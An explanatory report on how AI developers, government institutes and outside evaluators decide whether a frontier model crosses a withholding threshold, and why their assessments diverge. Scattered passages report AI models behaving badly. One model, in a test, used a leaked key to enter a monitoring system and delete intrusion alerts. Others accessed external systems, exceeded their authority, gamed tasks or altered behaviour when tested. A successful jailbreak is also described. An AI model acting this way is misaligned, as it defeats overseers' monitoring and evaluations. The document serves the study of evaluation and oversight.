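# Who decides whether an AI model must be withheld: disputed threshold decisions in agreements among developers

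## What is being decided when a model is held back, and who decides it today?

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. Several have publicly promised to restrict or withhold a model if it becomes able to do certain dangerous things. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve AI companies had published safety policies by December 2025 and that nine of them had set capability thresholds. The dangers cited most often are help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

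Each company made its promise separately. Under a release agreement, several developers, called signatories, would instead share one commitment on when they may release a model and when they must hold it back. The withholding threshold is the level of capability or risk at which they must hold it back.

Suppose such an agreement exists and one signatory has a new model ready. Its staff have run capability evaluations, which test what the model can do in a dangerous field, and they conclude that it falls below the threshold for cyberattack. A government institute (a state body that tests AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute, UK AISI, or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI) got the model to do more and concludes that it is above the threshold. An outside evaluator, a non-government organisation independent of the developer, had the model for four days and will not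 say whether it crosses the threshold. A rival will release a comparable model next week.

Someone has to decide whether a particular model has crossed the threshold (the threshold determination) and whether the developer must accept a hold, a temporary stop on release, while the other signatories argue. The signatories could give both decisions to a joint body, an organisation set up by or for them to make or review determinations. If they give the decisions to no one, both stay with the developer.

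How much harm a wrong decision does depends on how the model is released. In a hosted release, users reach the model only through the developer's servers, so the developer can monitor what they do, add safeguards (measures that stop users from getting dangerous help the model could otherwise give) and withdraw access if the decision turns out to be mistaken. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers produced by training. Anyone can then copy, run and alter the model, including by removing its safeguards, and no one can recall it.

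### From the wording of a threshold to a decision

Deciding whether to withhold a model takes five steps. Someone words the threshold, chooses the tests, elicits the model's best performance, infers from the results how dangerous the model would be in the real world, and decides what to do about it. OpenAI took a model called Astra through all five steps for cyberattack risk in the summer of 2026, and made enough of the process public for outsiders to follow.

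OpenAI has two threshold levels, High and Critical. *OpenAI's Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs*, an agency report in Free Press Journal, gives a fairly full account of the Critical level for cyberattack. A model reaches that level if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about), across levels of severity, in multiple hardened and critical real-world systems without human intervention. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad objective.

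Nearly every word of this is open to dispute, including how many systems count as "multiple" and who certifies that a system is hardened. The wording on human help also varies between accounts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) uses "little or no human guidance", while OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company's announcement of 1 September 2026, uses "without a person guiding each step". A model that gets stuck once in a long attack and needs an expert to free it would miss the strictest of these descriptions but might well meet the loosest. OpenAI was presumably summarising for a general audience and did not intend to change its threshold, but two testers who start from different summaries can reach different verdicts in good faith.

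The differences between companies are larger, and they are clearest in the thresholds for biological weapons, which METR set side by side. OpenAI's High level concerns novices with a basic technical background, and the company asks whether a model gives them meaningful help towards known threats compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks how much additional severe harm to expect compared with a baseline without generative AI. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios. A model that helps a novice a good deal, but no more than a rival's released model already does, can still exceed OpenAI's threshold because the comparison is with 2021, though it arguably falls below Meta's because the help is no longer unique. The two companies could therefore reach different decisions from the same test data, even if each read its own policy correctly.

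Developers could avoid some of these problems with another kind of threshold, but each kind has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, reviewed the options in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Training compute is easy to measure but a poor proxy for danger, because better algorithms may let developers build high-risk systems with less of it. An explicit limit on risk, like the limits aviation regulators set per flight hour, would come closest to what people care about, but there is little historical data from which to estimate the risk from AI. Capability thresholds became the usual compromise because they can be measured well enough to use, though they indicate danger only indirectly.

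Once the wording of a threshold is fixed, testers choose the tests. They can't test a model's ability to break into a working bank or power station on the real thing, so they build stand-ins and decide which ones count as hardened, real-world systems. They also have to isolate these test environments. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened its isolation and network controls after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). However, a well-isolated test environment is likely to resemble the open networks of a real attack less closely. Companies also differ in how tightly they tie the test to the threshold. xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, as METR notes, whereas Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds for their flexibility. Where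 a benchmark score is the threshold, the people who choose the benchmark in effect set the threshold.

Elicitation is the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, extra computing or further training. OpenAI's finding on Astra was conditional on elicitation. The company wrote that the model can do these things "with the right tools and access". A tester who supplies neither will see weaker performance. Under-elicitation is testing with so little effort that the result understates what the model can do. Only seven of the twelve policies in METR's survey contain a commitment on elicitation.

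Time limits elicitation as well. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with Astra before the model's release but got four. Under AEF-1, a standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. In four days a tester may be able to show that a model can do something dangerous, but showing that it cannot is much harder.

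Someone then has to judge how much real danger the test results indicate. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make results informative outside the settings of the test. A model that breaks into a replica has demonstrated a skill, but whether it could get past a bank whose security staff are watching also depends on who has access to the model and what the defenders have at their disposal. Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Evaluators worry that models increasingly notice when they are being tested and change their behaviour to pass.

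On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote that, based on preliminary evaluations, it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. On 1 September, after further evaluations, it wrote that it now believed Astra met the threshold. Which of these beliefs should trigger the consequences depends on the standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence must be before a threshold counts as crossed. OpenAI had already taken precautions in August, when, according to Help Net Security, it paused activities involving Astra that fell short of its stricter security requirements. The industry has not settled this question, and the Frontier Model Forum's list of open questions includes how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold.

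The last decision is whether to act, and a company may still release a model that has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) commits the company not to deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the Critical level, it must also have safeguards in place during development. OpenAI must therefore also judge whether the safeguards are good enough. It judged that they were for Astra, which it declared Critical on 1 September and, AFP reported, began to roll out on 3 September.

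A signatory of a release agreement could likewise accept all of the government institute's test results, concede that the model alone exceeds the threshold, and still maintain that its safeguards bring the risk back below it. That argument is serious for a hosted release but weak for an open-weight release, since users can remove the safeguards. Whoever drafts a withholding threshold has to specify whether it applies to the model alone or to the model with its safeguards, or the signatories will be arguing about two different things.

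### Who decides inside the companies

OpenAI's written decision process starts with the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders from across the company that oversees the Preparedness Framework. The group approves the threat models behind the thresholds, which gives it some influence over how the thresholds are worded, and reviews whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the group's recommendations range from approving deployment to requesting further evaluation or stronger protections, and that they go to "OpenAI Leadership for final decisions". Under the framework, leadership may approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. Everyone involved either works for OpenAI or sits on its board.

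In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach when it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit Californian and European law. In August it was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, so the procedure may change. In November OpenAI named four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, as its first embedded assessors, to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a part on oversight and dispute resolution. Being embedded does not by itself give an assessor the power to stop a release.

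Developers tell the public their conclusion and often publish a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. NPR found that developers can give few details of how they reached their results, and Conrad Stosz of the research non-profit Transluce called transparency in the field "quite poor overall right now".

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta structured their policies similarly. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, paired each Capability Threshold with Required Safeguards. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defined Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Meta has published the weights of many of its models, so its policy has to cover releases that it cannot take back. Its Frontier AI Framework commits the company to stop development if a model reaches the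 critical level and the company cannot mitigate the risk. That response is blunter than OpenAI's but reasonable for an open-weight developer, although somebody again has to judge whether the risk can be mitigated.

Outsiders often cannot tell who decides whether to hold a model back. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found it unclear who has the final decision or a veto, and found that most companies avoid firm commitments by using phrases like "may consider", even for steps as large as pausing development. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, so a rival's conduct can affect the decision.

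Anthropic scored highest on having a responsible person, with 75%, because it alone described something like an executive risk officer in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned a related role and scored 25% each, and the median company scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues graded documents, which they caution may not match practice, so a company could have a clear line of authority that it has never published. A rival or a government institute that wanted to contest that company's determination still would not know whom to address.

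A company that decides alone can still decide against its commercial interest. On 28 September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, and Reuters relayed, that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope of its authority. OpenAI wrote in its November post *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had held the model back, and named the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee in the same post.

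The episode is good evidence that internal review can stop a flagship product, but weaker evidence that thresholds work. OpenAI reportedly held the model back because of how it behaved, while the categories the company tracks, as METR lists them, are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It is unclear whether any written capability threshold obliged OpenAI to act. The company ran the tests, interpreted the results and imposed the hold, and it can presumably lift the hold on its own too. If a release agreement had bound OpenAI, the other signatories would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of each step, unless the agreement gave someone else the right to check.

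### What developers have promised together

Three shared commitments bear on the decision to hold back a model: the Seoul commitments of 2024, the White House accord of September 2026 and the Paris call of November 2026. None of them names an adjudicator, a person or body whose job is to decide whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

The closest example of an agreement among developers to withhold models is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Four more had joined by December 2025, according to METR. The signatories undertook to publish safety policies with thresholds at which they would regard a severe risk as intolerable, to assess whether their models had breached them, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. The last promise amounts to a withholding rule,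 but each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own models, with outside advice where it thinks fit. Differences like the one between OpenAI's comparison with 2021 and Meta's "uniquely enable" criterion are therefore to be expected.

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements. The companies agreed to four layers of control: technical controls on their models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

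The auditor's task, according to the clauses reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could confirm that they are without judging whether the model is too dangerous to release, and the signatories set no threshold for making that judgment. They also did not agree on a common auditor or a single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so six auditors at six companies could apply six methods. The signatories did promise to meet and establish standards and best practices, which could in principle include a common threshold.

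The Paris call for AI safety and security followed on 9 November 2026, at a meeting that President Macron hosted. Governments signed alongside companies this time, though the published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which remained open to new endorsements, lists six states and ten companies. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, leaving out Sakana AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are on both lists. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories share no limits on risk.

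The signatories did commit to building a common framework for evaluation and risk management, which could one day settle how thresholds are worded and which tests are used. Developers also promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, and acknowledged the danger of users removing safeguards. Their commitment on outside testing is looser, since they will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. The signatories committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems for incidents and warning signs, and left open only whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what it would cover. BetaKit noted that it was not yet clear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

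One clause suggests that national authorities could adjudicate. In it, the signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. They do not say which authorities they mean, or what happens when two of them disagree about one model. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the competent authority would presumably be American, but the United States has not signed.

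## Why do competent evaluators disagree about the same model?

Two authorities can reach opposite conclusions about the same model even if both are competent and neither benefits from a particular answer. They may interpret the threshold differently, run the model in different software, count successes differently, or do too few runs to tell whether the model crosses the threshold. A developer may also test its own model weakly because it benefits from a low score, but that is a separate problem.

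### Two disputes over wording

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as having High capability for cyberattack. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that its own Preparedness Framework requires at that level. The safeguards address misalignment, in which a model deceives its developers, sabotages their research or hides what it can do. SB 53, a California law in force since January, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If the Midas Project was right, OpenAI had broken the law and could face millions of dollars in fines.

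The argument concerns the table row for High cyber capability in OpenAI's framework, which has one column for the risk and another for the safeguards. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The risk column describes how a model that could bypass OpenAI's sandboxing or monitoring might compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk, but that sentence begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

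The Midas Project read the safeguards column literally, while OpenAI read it as subject to the condition in the risk column. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and explained that it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy, which it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, responded that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

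OpenAI's reading has some logic. A safeguard exists to deal with the risk in the neighbouring column, and if that risk needs autonomy, a model without autonomy arguably doesn't need the safeguard. But the framework lists a lack of autonomous capability among the claims OpenAI can make to show that its protection against a misaligned model is good enough. So the framework already had a place for this argument, in the safeguards report that goes to the Safety Advisory Group. Instead, OpenAI used it to claim that the requirement did not apply, and acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use, which works after the fact, would not have been adequate for such a report.

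The timing also counts against the company, since it published its intended meaning alongside the model that would otherwise have been in breach. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis online by April 2025, had interpreted High cyber capability as "probably" triggering misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. That interpretation is close to the Midas Project's and was written long before there was a model in dispute.

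Agreeing on the wording would not have ended the dispute, because even on OpenAI's reading someone has to decide whether the model has long-range autonomy, and OpenAI had no robust test for it. The company relied on substitutes such as the TerminalBench benchmark and on its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The evidence in OpenAI's system card is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex failed the hardest scenarios for evading defences, but OpenAI wrote that its results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and CAISI found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours.

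Nobody outside the company had ruled when Nolan wrote, and the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) had made a broader complaint about OpenAI's framework, stated in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*.

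Anthropic's case is different because the company itself published both sides of the apparent contradiction. In June 2026 it released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for the public, has extra safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, for vetted partners, has some of those safeguards lifted. The relevant threshold, CB-2, concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) defines a model as crossing CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, meaning that a well-resourced team using the model could get from design to deployment without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists.

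Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross that threshold, but that without safeguards it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". These findings are consistent because the threshold depends on whether the model replaces the expert. A model can stay below the threshold even if it makes a team of experts faster and more likely to succeed, as Anthropic thought Mythos 5 probably would.

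The wording seems to have changed shortly before. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary, defines the threshold for an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, as the ability to "significantly help threat actors" obtain and use weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. If the summary is accurate, the criterion changed from help to substitution. Mythos 5 would come considerably closer to meeting the older threshold, although Anthropic did not find that its help extended to weapons of that scale.

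The newer definition leaves open how much expertise a model has to replace. Anthropic thought substitution for world-class experts "may now be possible in a few areas", but that the model could not replace most forms of their expertise. Someone who thinks replacing one specialist at one critical step is enough could accept every test result and still conclude that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2.

Anthropic's strongest evidence that the model had crossed the threshold came from an exercise on a harmless version of the problem. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them plant disease specialists and three generalists, were each paired with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Two of the three generalist teams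 beat all three specialist teams. The generalists' result is striking, but six teams are too few to make it strong evidence. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. If it did make a difference, a single excellent pair could have hidden it.

Anthropic weighed this against the model's weak open-ended ideas and poor strategic judgment, including its tendency to carry out plans even after detecting flaws in them. The company could not test in a laboratory whether the biological designs would work. It placed the model "near the border" of the threshold.

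In September Anthropic reached the same verdict on the next version, Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the published evidence, agreed that the model was probably below CB-2 but found the evidence too thin for the more powerful models to come. The human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons, and Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of these risks.

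The verdict on Fable 5 had less practical effect than it might have, because Anthropic launched the public model with almost all biology queries blocked (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*). A developer acting alone can take such precautions even when a model falls below its threshold. If a release agreement required developers to withhold a model that reached CB-2 but required nothing for one that narrowly missed it, the model's release would depend on how the word "substitute" was interpreted.

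### The software around the model

A language model needs a harness to operate a computer or play a game. The harness is the software that passes the model the task, gives it tools and manages what stays in its context as the task gets longer. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports two scores for the model on a set of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

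Both scores are valid. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare models from different companies, since all of them get the same harness. The 99.9% score better indicates what Astra can do with tools that suit it. ARC-AGI-3 does not test for dangerous capabilities, but if a hacking test showed the same gap, the choice of harness could decide whether a model crosses a threshold. A malicious user will use the better harness if it is available. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for testing with the best harnesses (which it calls scaffolds) that exist at the time, and treats the result of any single elicitation attempt as a lower bound on what the model can do.

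Evaluators can disagree about which of two models is better at cyberattacks. OpenAI ran its models through 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, called its Cyber Range. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80% of them, and an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, passed 47%. Irregular, an outside security company, tested a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex on its own challenges, and the older model did better in two of three categories. GPT-5.2 Thinking succeeded in 100% of runs on network attacks and 80% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 86% and 72% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Both models scored 53% on evading detection.

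Irregular had run GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's Codex software and used its own harness for the comparison with GPT-5.2 Thinking. The harness may explain why the ranking flipped, but Irregular's challenges also differed from OpenAI's, and the published figures aren't enough to separate the two explanations. Someone would have to run both models on the same challenges in both harnesses.

Irregular also tried GPT-5.3-Codex on CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out multistage attacks under realistic constraints. The model solved none of it, though it completed four in five of the scenarios on OpenAI's range. Two evaluators who each had only one of these tests would have disagreed about whether the model could complete such an attack. OpenAI considers its range easier to attack than a real network, because the simulated targets have no active defenders and less clutter,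 but it still treated the model as High as a precaution.

The time and computing a tester allows have a similar effect. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, models analyse a set of RNA sequences and design new ones, and Anthropic compares them with people who spent two or three hours on the task. The models had a two-hour tool budget and a million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). The reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 decision estimated that the people had received two to ten times more resources, and suspected that the test had not drawn out the models' full ability. Anthropic's results for Mythos 5 partly support this suspicion. When the company gave the model 24 hours, two million tokens and reports on eight earlier attempts, it improved on all but one of the measures. But that variant changed several things at once, and access to earlier attempts may have helped more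 than the extra time.

### What counts as a success

Testers who have agreed on everything so far can still give very different scores to the same recorded runs.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it reported time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how cheating was counted. A model cheats when it passes a task in a way the task's designers did not intend, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the test. Counting such runs as failures lowers the estimate, counting them as successes raises it, and discarding them generally gives something in between. METR does not regard these figures as robust, and had already warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

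If a model copies the answer to a programming problem, it should fail the test because it has not shown that it can program. It is less clear that cheating should count as a failure in a hacking test, because breaking in by a route that nobody planned for is part of hacking.

OpenAI had to decide how to score an unintended solution when it tested GPT-5.3-Codex. In one Cyber Range scenario, the model had to get past software that watches for intruders, and it set off too many alerts. It then found a key left in a log, used it to enter the monitoring system, deleted the alerts and took the target data. OpenAI described this and a similar incident as "realistic but unintended tradecraft". It closed the hole, the model failed to find another way, and OpenAI recorded the scenario as a failure. Had OpenAI counted the original break-in, the model would have passed 13 of 15 scenarios (87%) instead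 of 12 (80%).

The number of attempts matters too. A scenario in the Cyber Range counts as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 trials. If the model succeeds with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent, it passes with probability

$$1-(1-p)^{16}.$$

A model that succeeds in one trial in ten therefore passes about 81% of the time, and one that succeeds in one in twenty passes 56% of the time. OpenAI uses the average success rate over three attempts for another of its tests, CVE-Bench, where the model that succeeds in one trial in ten would score 10%.

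The appropriate rule depends on the attacker. An attacker who can retry unnoticed needs the model to succeed only once, while one whose target will notice the first failure needs it to succeed nearly every time. OpenAI lists consistency among the three skills that severe cyber incidents have required.

Retries also complicate the judgment on safeguards. UK AISI spent about ten hours on a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards. The jailbreak worked on 78% of a set of forbidden cyber requests when each could be tried up to 200 times. OpenAI still found the remaining risk acceptable, partly because it expected such jailbreaks to be hard to discover and partly because it expected its monitoring to catch the people who used them. Finding one in about ten hours is some evidence that they are not so hard to discover. The effect of monitoring is harder to judge, because the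 78% figure matters less if OpenAI would ban an account well before its 200th try.

Other scoring rules are easy to miss. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes so that it does not mistake them for inability. Its charts, however, show a dip for GPT-5.2 Thinking on a biology test because the model refused or gave a deliberately limited answer to 30% of the questions. An outsider working from the chart would underestimate the model. The same model's pass rate on the Cyber Range is 47% if the four of 15 scenarios without a result in OpenAI's table count as failures, and 64% if they are excluded.

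Anthropic regards a score above 0.80 on long virology tasks as notable. In its tests, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 on one of these tasks, while the later and stronger Mythos 5 scored 0.77 because it wrote shorter answers and left out small steps that earn credit under the marking scheme. Anthropic did not believe that Mythos 5 was less capable. That seems right, but the company relied on its own judgment over the score, which an outside evaluator bound to the marking scheme could not have done.

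### Which version, and how many runs

Developers keep training a model while others test it, so two evaluators may have tested different versions. For Mythos 5, Anthropic did its red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model, on an earlier version without the usual training against harmful requests. It ran its automated CB-2 tests on the final version. Anthropic expected the two versions to be similarly capable but did not compare them directly.

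UK AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a computer network. One completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the other in 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to show that the second version is twice as good. They would also be too few to justify releasing the first version and withholding the second under an agreement that set its withholding threshold at a success rate of 50%.

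A model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would succeed three times or fewer in 17% of such tests, and six times or more in 38% of them. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval. For $k$ successes in $n$ independent runs, the exact 95% interval runs from $p_L$ to $p_U$, where

$$P(X \ge k \mid p_L) = 0.025 \quad\text{and}\quad P(X \le k \mid p_U) = 0.025,$$

and $X$ is the number of successes one would see in $n$ runs at that rate. Any rate below $p_L$ would make a result as high as the one observed very unlikely, and any rate above $p_U$ would make one as low very unlikely. For 3 in 10 the interval runs from about 7% to 65%, and for 6 in 10 from about 26% to 88%. Both include 50%, so neither test settles on which side of the threshold the model falls.

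More runs narrow the interval, but slowly. If the first version kept succeeding 30% of the time, 30 runs would be enough to put the whole interval below the 50% threshold, because 9 successes in 30 runs give a range from about 15% to just under 50%. The second version is closer to the threshold, so it needs many more runs. With 60 successes in 100 runs, the lower end of its interval is still slightly below 50%. The lower end rises above 50% at about 110 runs, with 66 successes.

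These numbers are based on the assumption that the observed rate exactly equals the true rate. A tester planning the work has to allow for bad luck. The following figures are approximate.

| True success rate | Runs needed for an 80% chance of a clear verdict against a 50% threshold |
|---|---|
| 30% | 50 |
| 60% | 200 |
| 55% | 800 |

The number of runs needed to tell whether a model is above or below the threshold grows with the inverse square of its distance from the threshold, so halving the distance requires roughly four times as many. If a model is very close to the threshold, evaluators can't afford enough runs to decide, and the signatories would need a rule for undecided cases.

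The comparison between the two versions is just as weak. Two equally good versions with nine successes between them in 20 attempts would still differ by three or more successes about 37% of the time. A tester would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

Small samples may have affected a real determination. OpenAI said that GPT-5.2-Codex missed the High level because it was not consistent enough in its operations, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex met all the indicators. On CVE-Bench, the test OpenAI associates with consistency, the two models scored 87% and 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three runs out of 102, which chance could easily produce. OpenAI also relied on other evidence, including a much larger gap on the Cyber Range. But if CVE-Bench was what kept the earlier model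 below High, a very small difference in scores separated the two classifications.

Whether testers need more runs depends on the threshold. If it were the ability to complete the attack even occasionally, 3 successes in 10 attempts would be enough to show that the model had reached it. More runs on one simulated network also show only how the model performs on that network. A model that succeeds there in 60 of 100 attempts might fail on every other network, so a tester with a fixed budget may learn more from ten networks than from a hundred runs on one.

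### When government institutes test together

Government institutes have tested the same model side by side to find out how much of their disagreement comes from method. In November 2024, at the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore presented a joint test of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The test covered general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether the model invented facts when given a text to work from. The US Commerce Department reported that small differences in method could affect the results, as could the techniques used to optimise the model. A later exercise, in July 2025, included AI agents, which act through software tools, and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattack.

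The institutes in the first exercise were cooperating, had no stake in the outcome, and mostly tested ordinary skills with established benchmarks, yet their methods still affected the results. A developer and an institute that each run their own hacking tests on a model whose release is disputed should expect larger differences. They will struggle to find the causes unless they agree beforehand on the model version, the harness, the number of attempts and the scoring.

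### Which disagreements more testing can settle

Sample size is the easiest source of disagreement to remove. If UK AISI and a developer disagree because one saw an attack succeed 3 times in 10 and the other saw it succeed 6 times in 10, they can pool their methods and run the attack 200 times. Differences in model version are nearly as easy to remove if the developer gives the evaluator the version it plans to release and tells the evaluator when that version changes. When testers use different harnesses, they can measure the effect by running the model in both, as the ARC Prize Foundation did with Astra.

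Once they have both scores, though, someone has to choose which one the threshold refers to. That choice depends on whether the signatories want to compare models on equal terms or to know the worst that a well-equipped attacker could do. I expect most evaluators of dangerous capability to prefer the second.

 For a withholding threshold, the second is usually the better purpose.

Extra runs don't resolve a dispute about scoring. If METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol a thousand more times, it would get more precise versions of three different answers. Access to the recordings helps because each side can see which runs the other counted and why. The evaluators then have to decide whether completing a task by an unintended route shows the skill they are worried about, and the answer may differ between a programming task and a break-in.

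The CB-2 decision involves both kinds of problem. Repeating the exercise with thirty teams could show Anthropic whether generalists with the model really match specialists, but not whether matching them in a few areas amounts to "substituting" for scarce expertise. Whether the designs would work is also a factual question, but testers may never answer it because finding out could mean building the weapon.

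Even a perfect test of long-range autonomy would not necessarily have settled the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex. Both readings of the framework would have required the safeguards if the test had found autonomy. But if it had found none, OpenAI and the Midas Project would have agreed about the model and still disagreed about whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

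## Does a developer gain by testing its own model weakly?

Even evaluators with nothing at stake often disagree. A developer that tests its own model also has a financial interest in the result, because under a release agreement a high score could keep an expensive product off the market. Whether the developer gains by testing weakly depends on how much a hold would cost, how likely outsiders are to discover the model's true capabilities later, and what happens to the developer if they do. At present, it probably does gain where crossing a threshold really means withholding the model.

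### How a test ends up too weak

A model can score low without anyone falsifying a result, because a team that is short of time makes a series of ordinary, defensible choices that each tend to lower the score.

The team may give the model only one or two attempts and so miss an attack that succeeds only occasionally. It may also use a general-purpose harness, because a better one takes skilled people weeks to build. METR put two to three engineer-weeks into tuning the harnesses for two of the models in its time-horizon research and did less tuning for the others, according to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a study of how harnesses change scores.

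A developer can also easily skip further training before a test. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*, their proposal for outside audits of AI companies, that testers who want to find the worst case need a version without guardrails, since refusals can hide ability. Training that version on tasks like those in the test may reveal more ability, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do the same. A team may also test an early version because the final one isn't ready until just before launch, and so miss any abilities added in the last weeks of training.

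Outsiders are least likely to notice the choice of when to stop testing. A team will look for a bug in the test after an alarming score but is inclined to move on after a reassuring one. If tests err in both directions, this habit corrects the errors that overstate the danger and leaves the ones that understate it.

Researchers with no product to sell also test AI models weakly. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of 12,202 academic papers that evaluate AI, found that the median paper lagged 10.45 points behind the frontier of its day on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. A weak test is therefore poor evidence of bad faith, so a developer that tests weakly on purpose is hard to catch.

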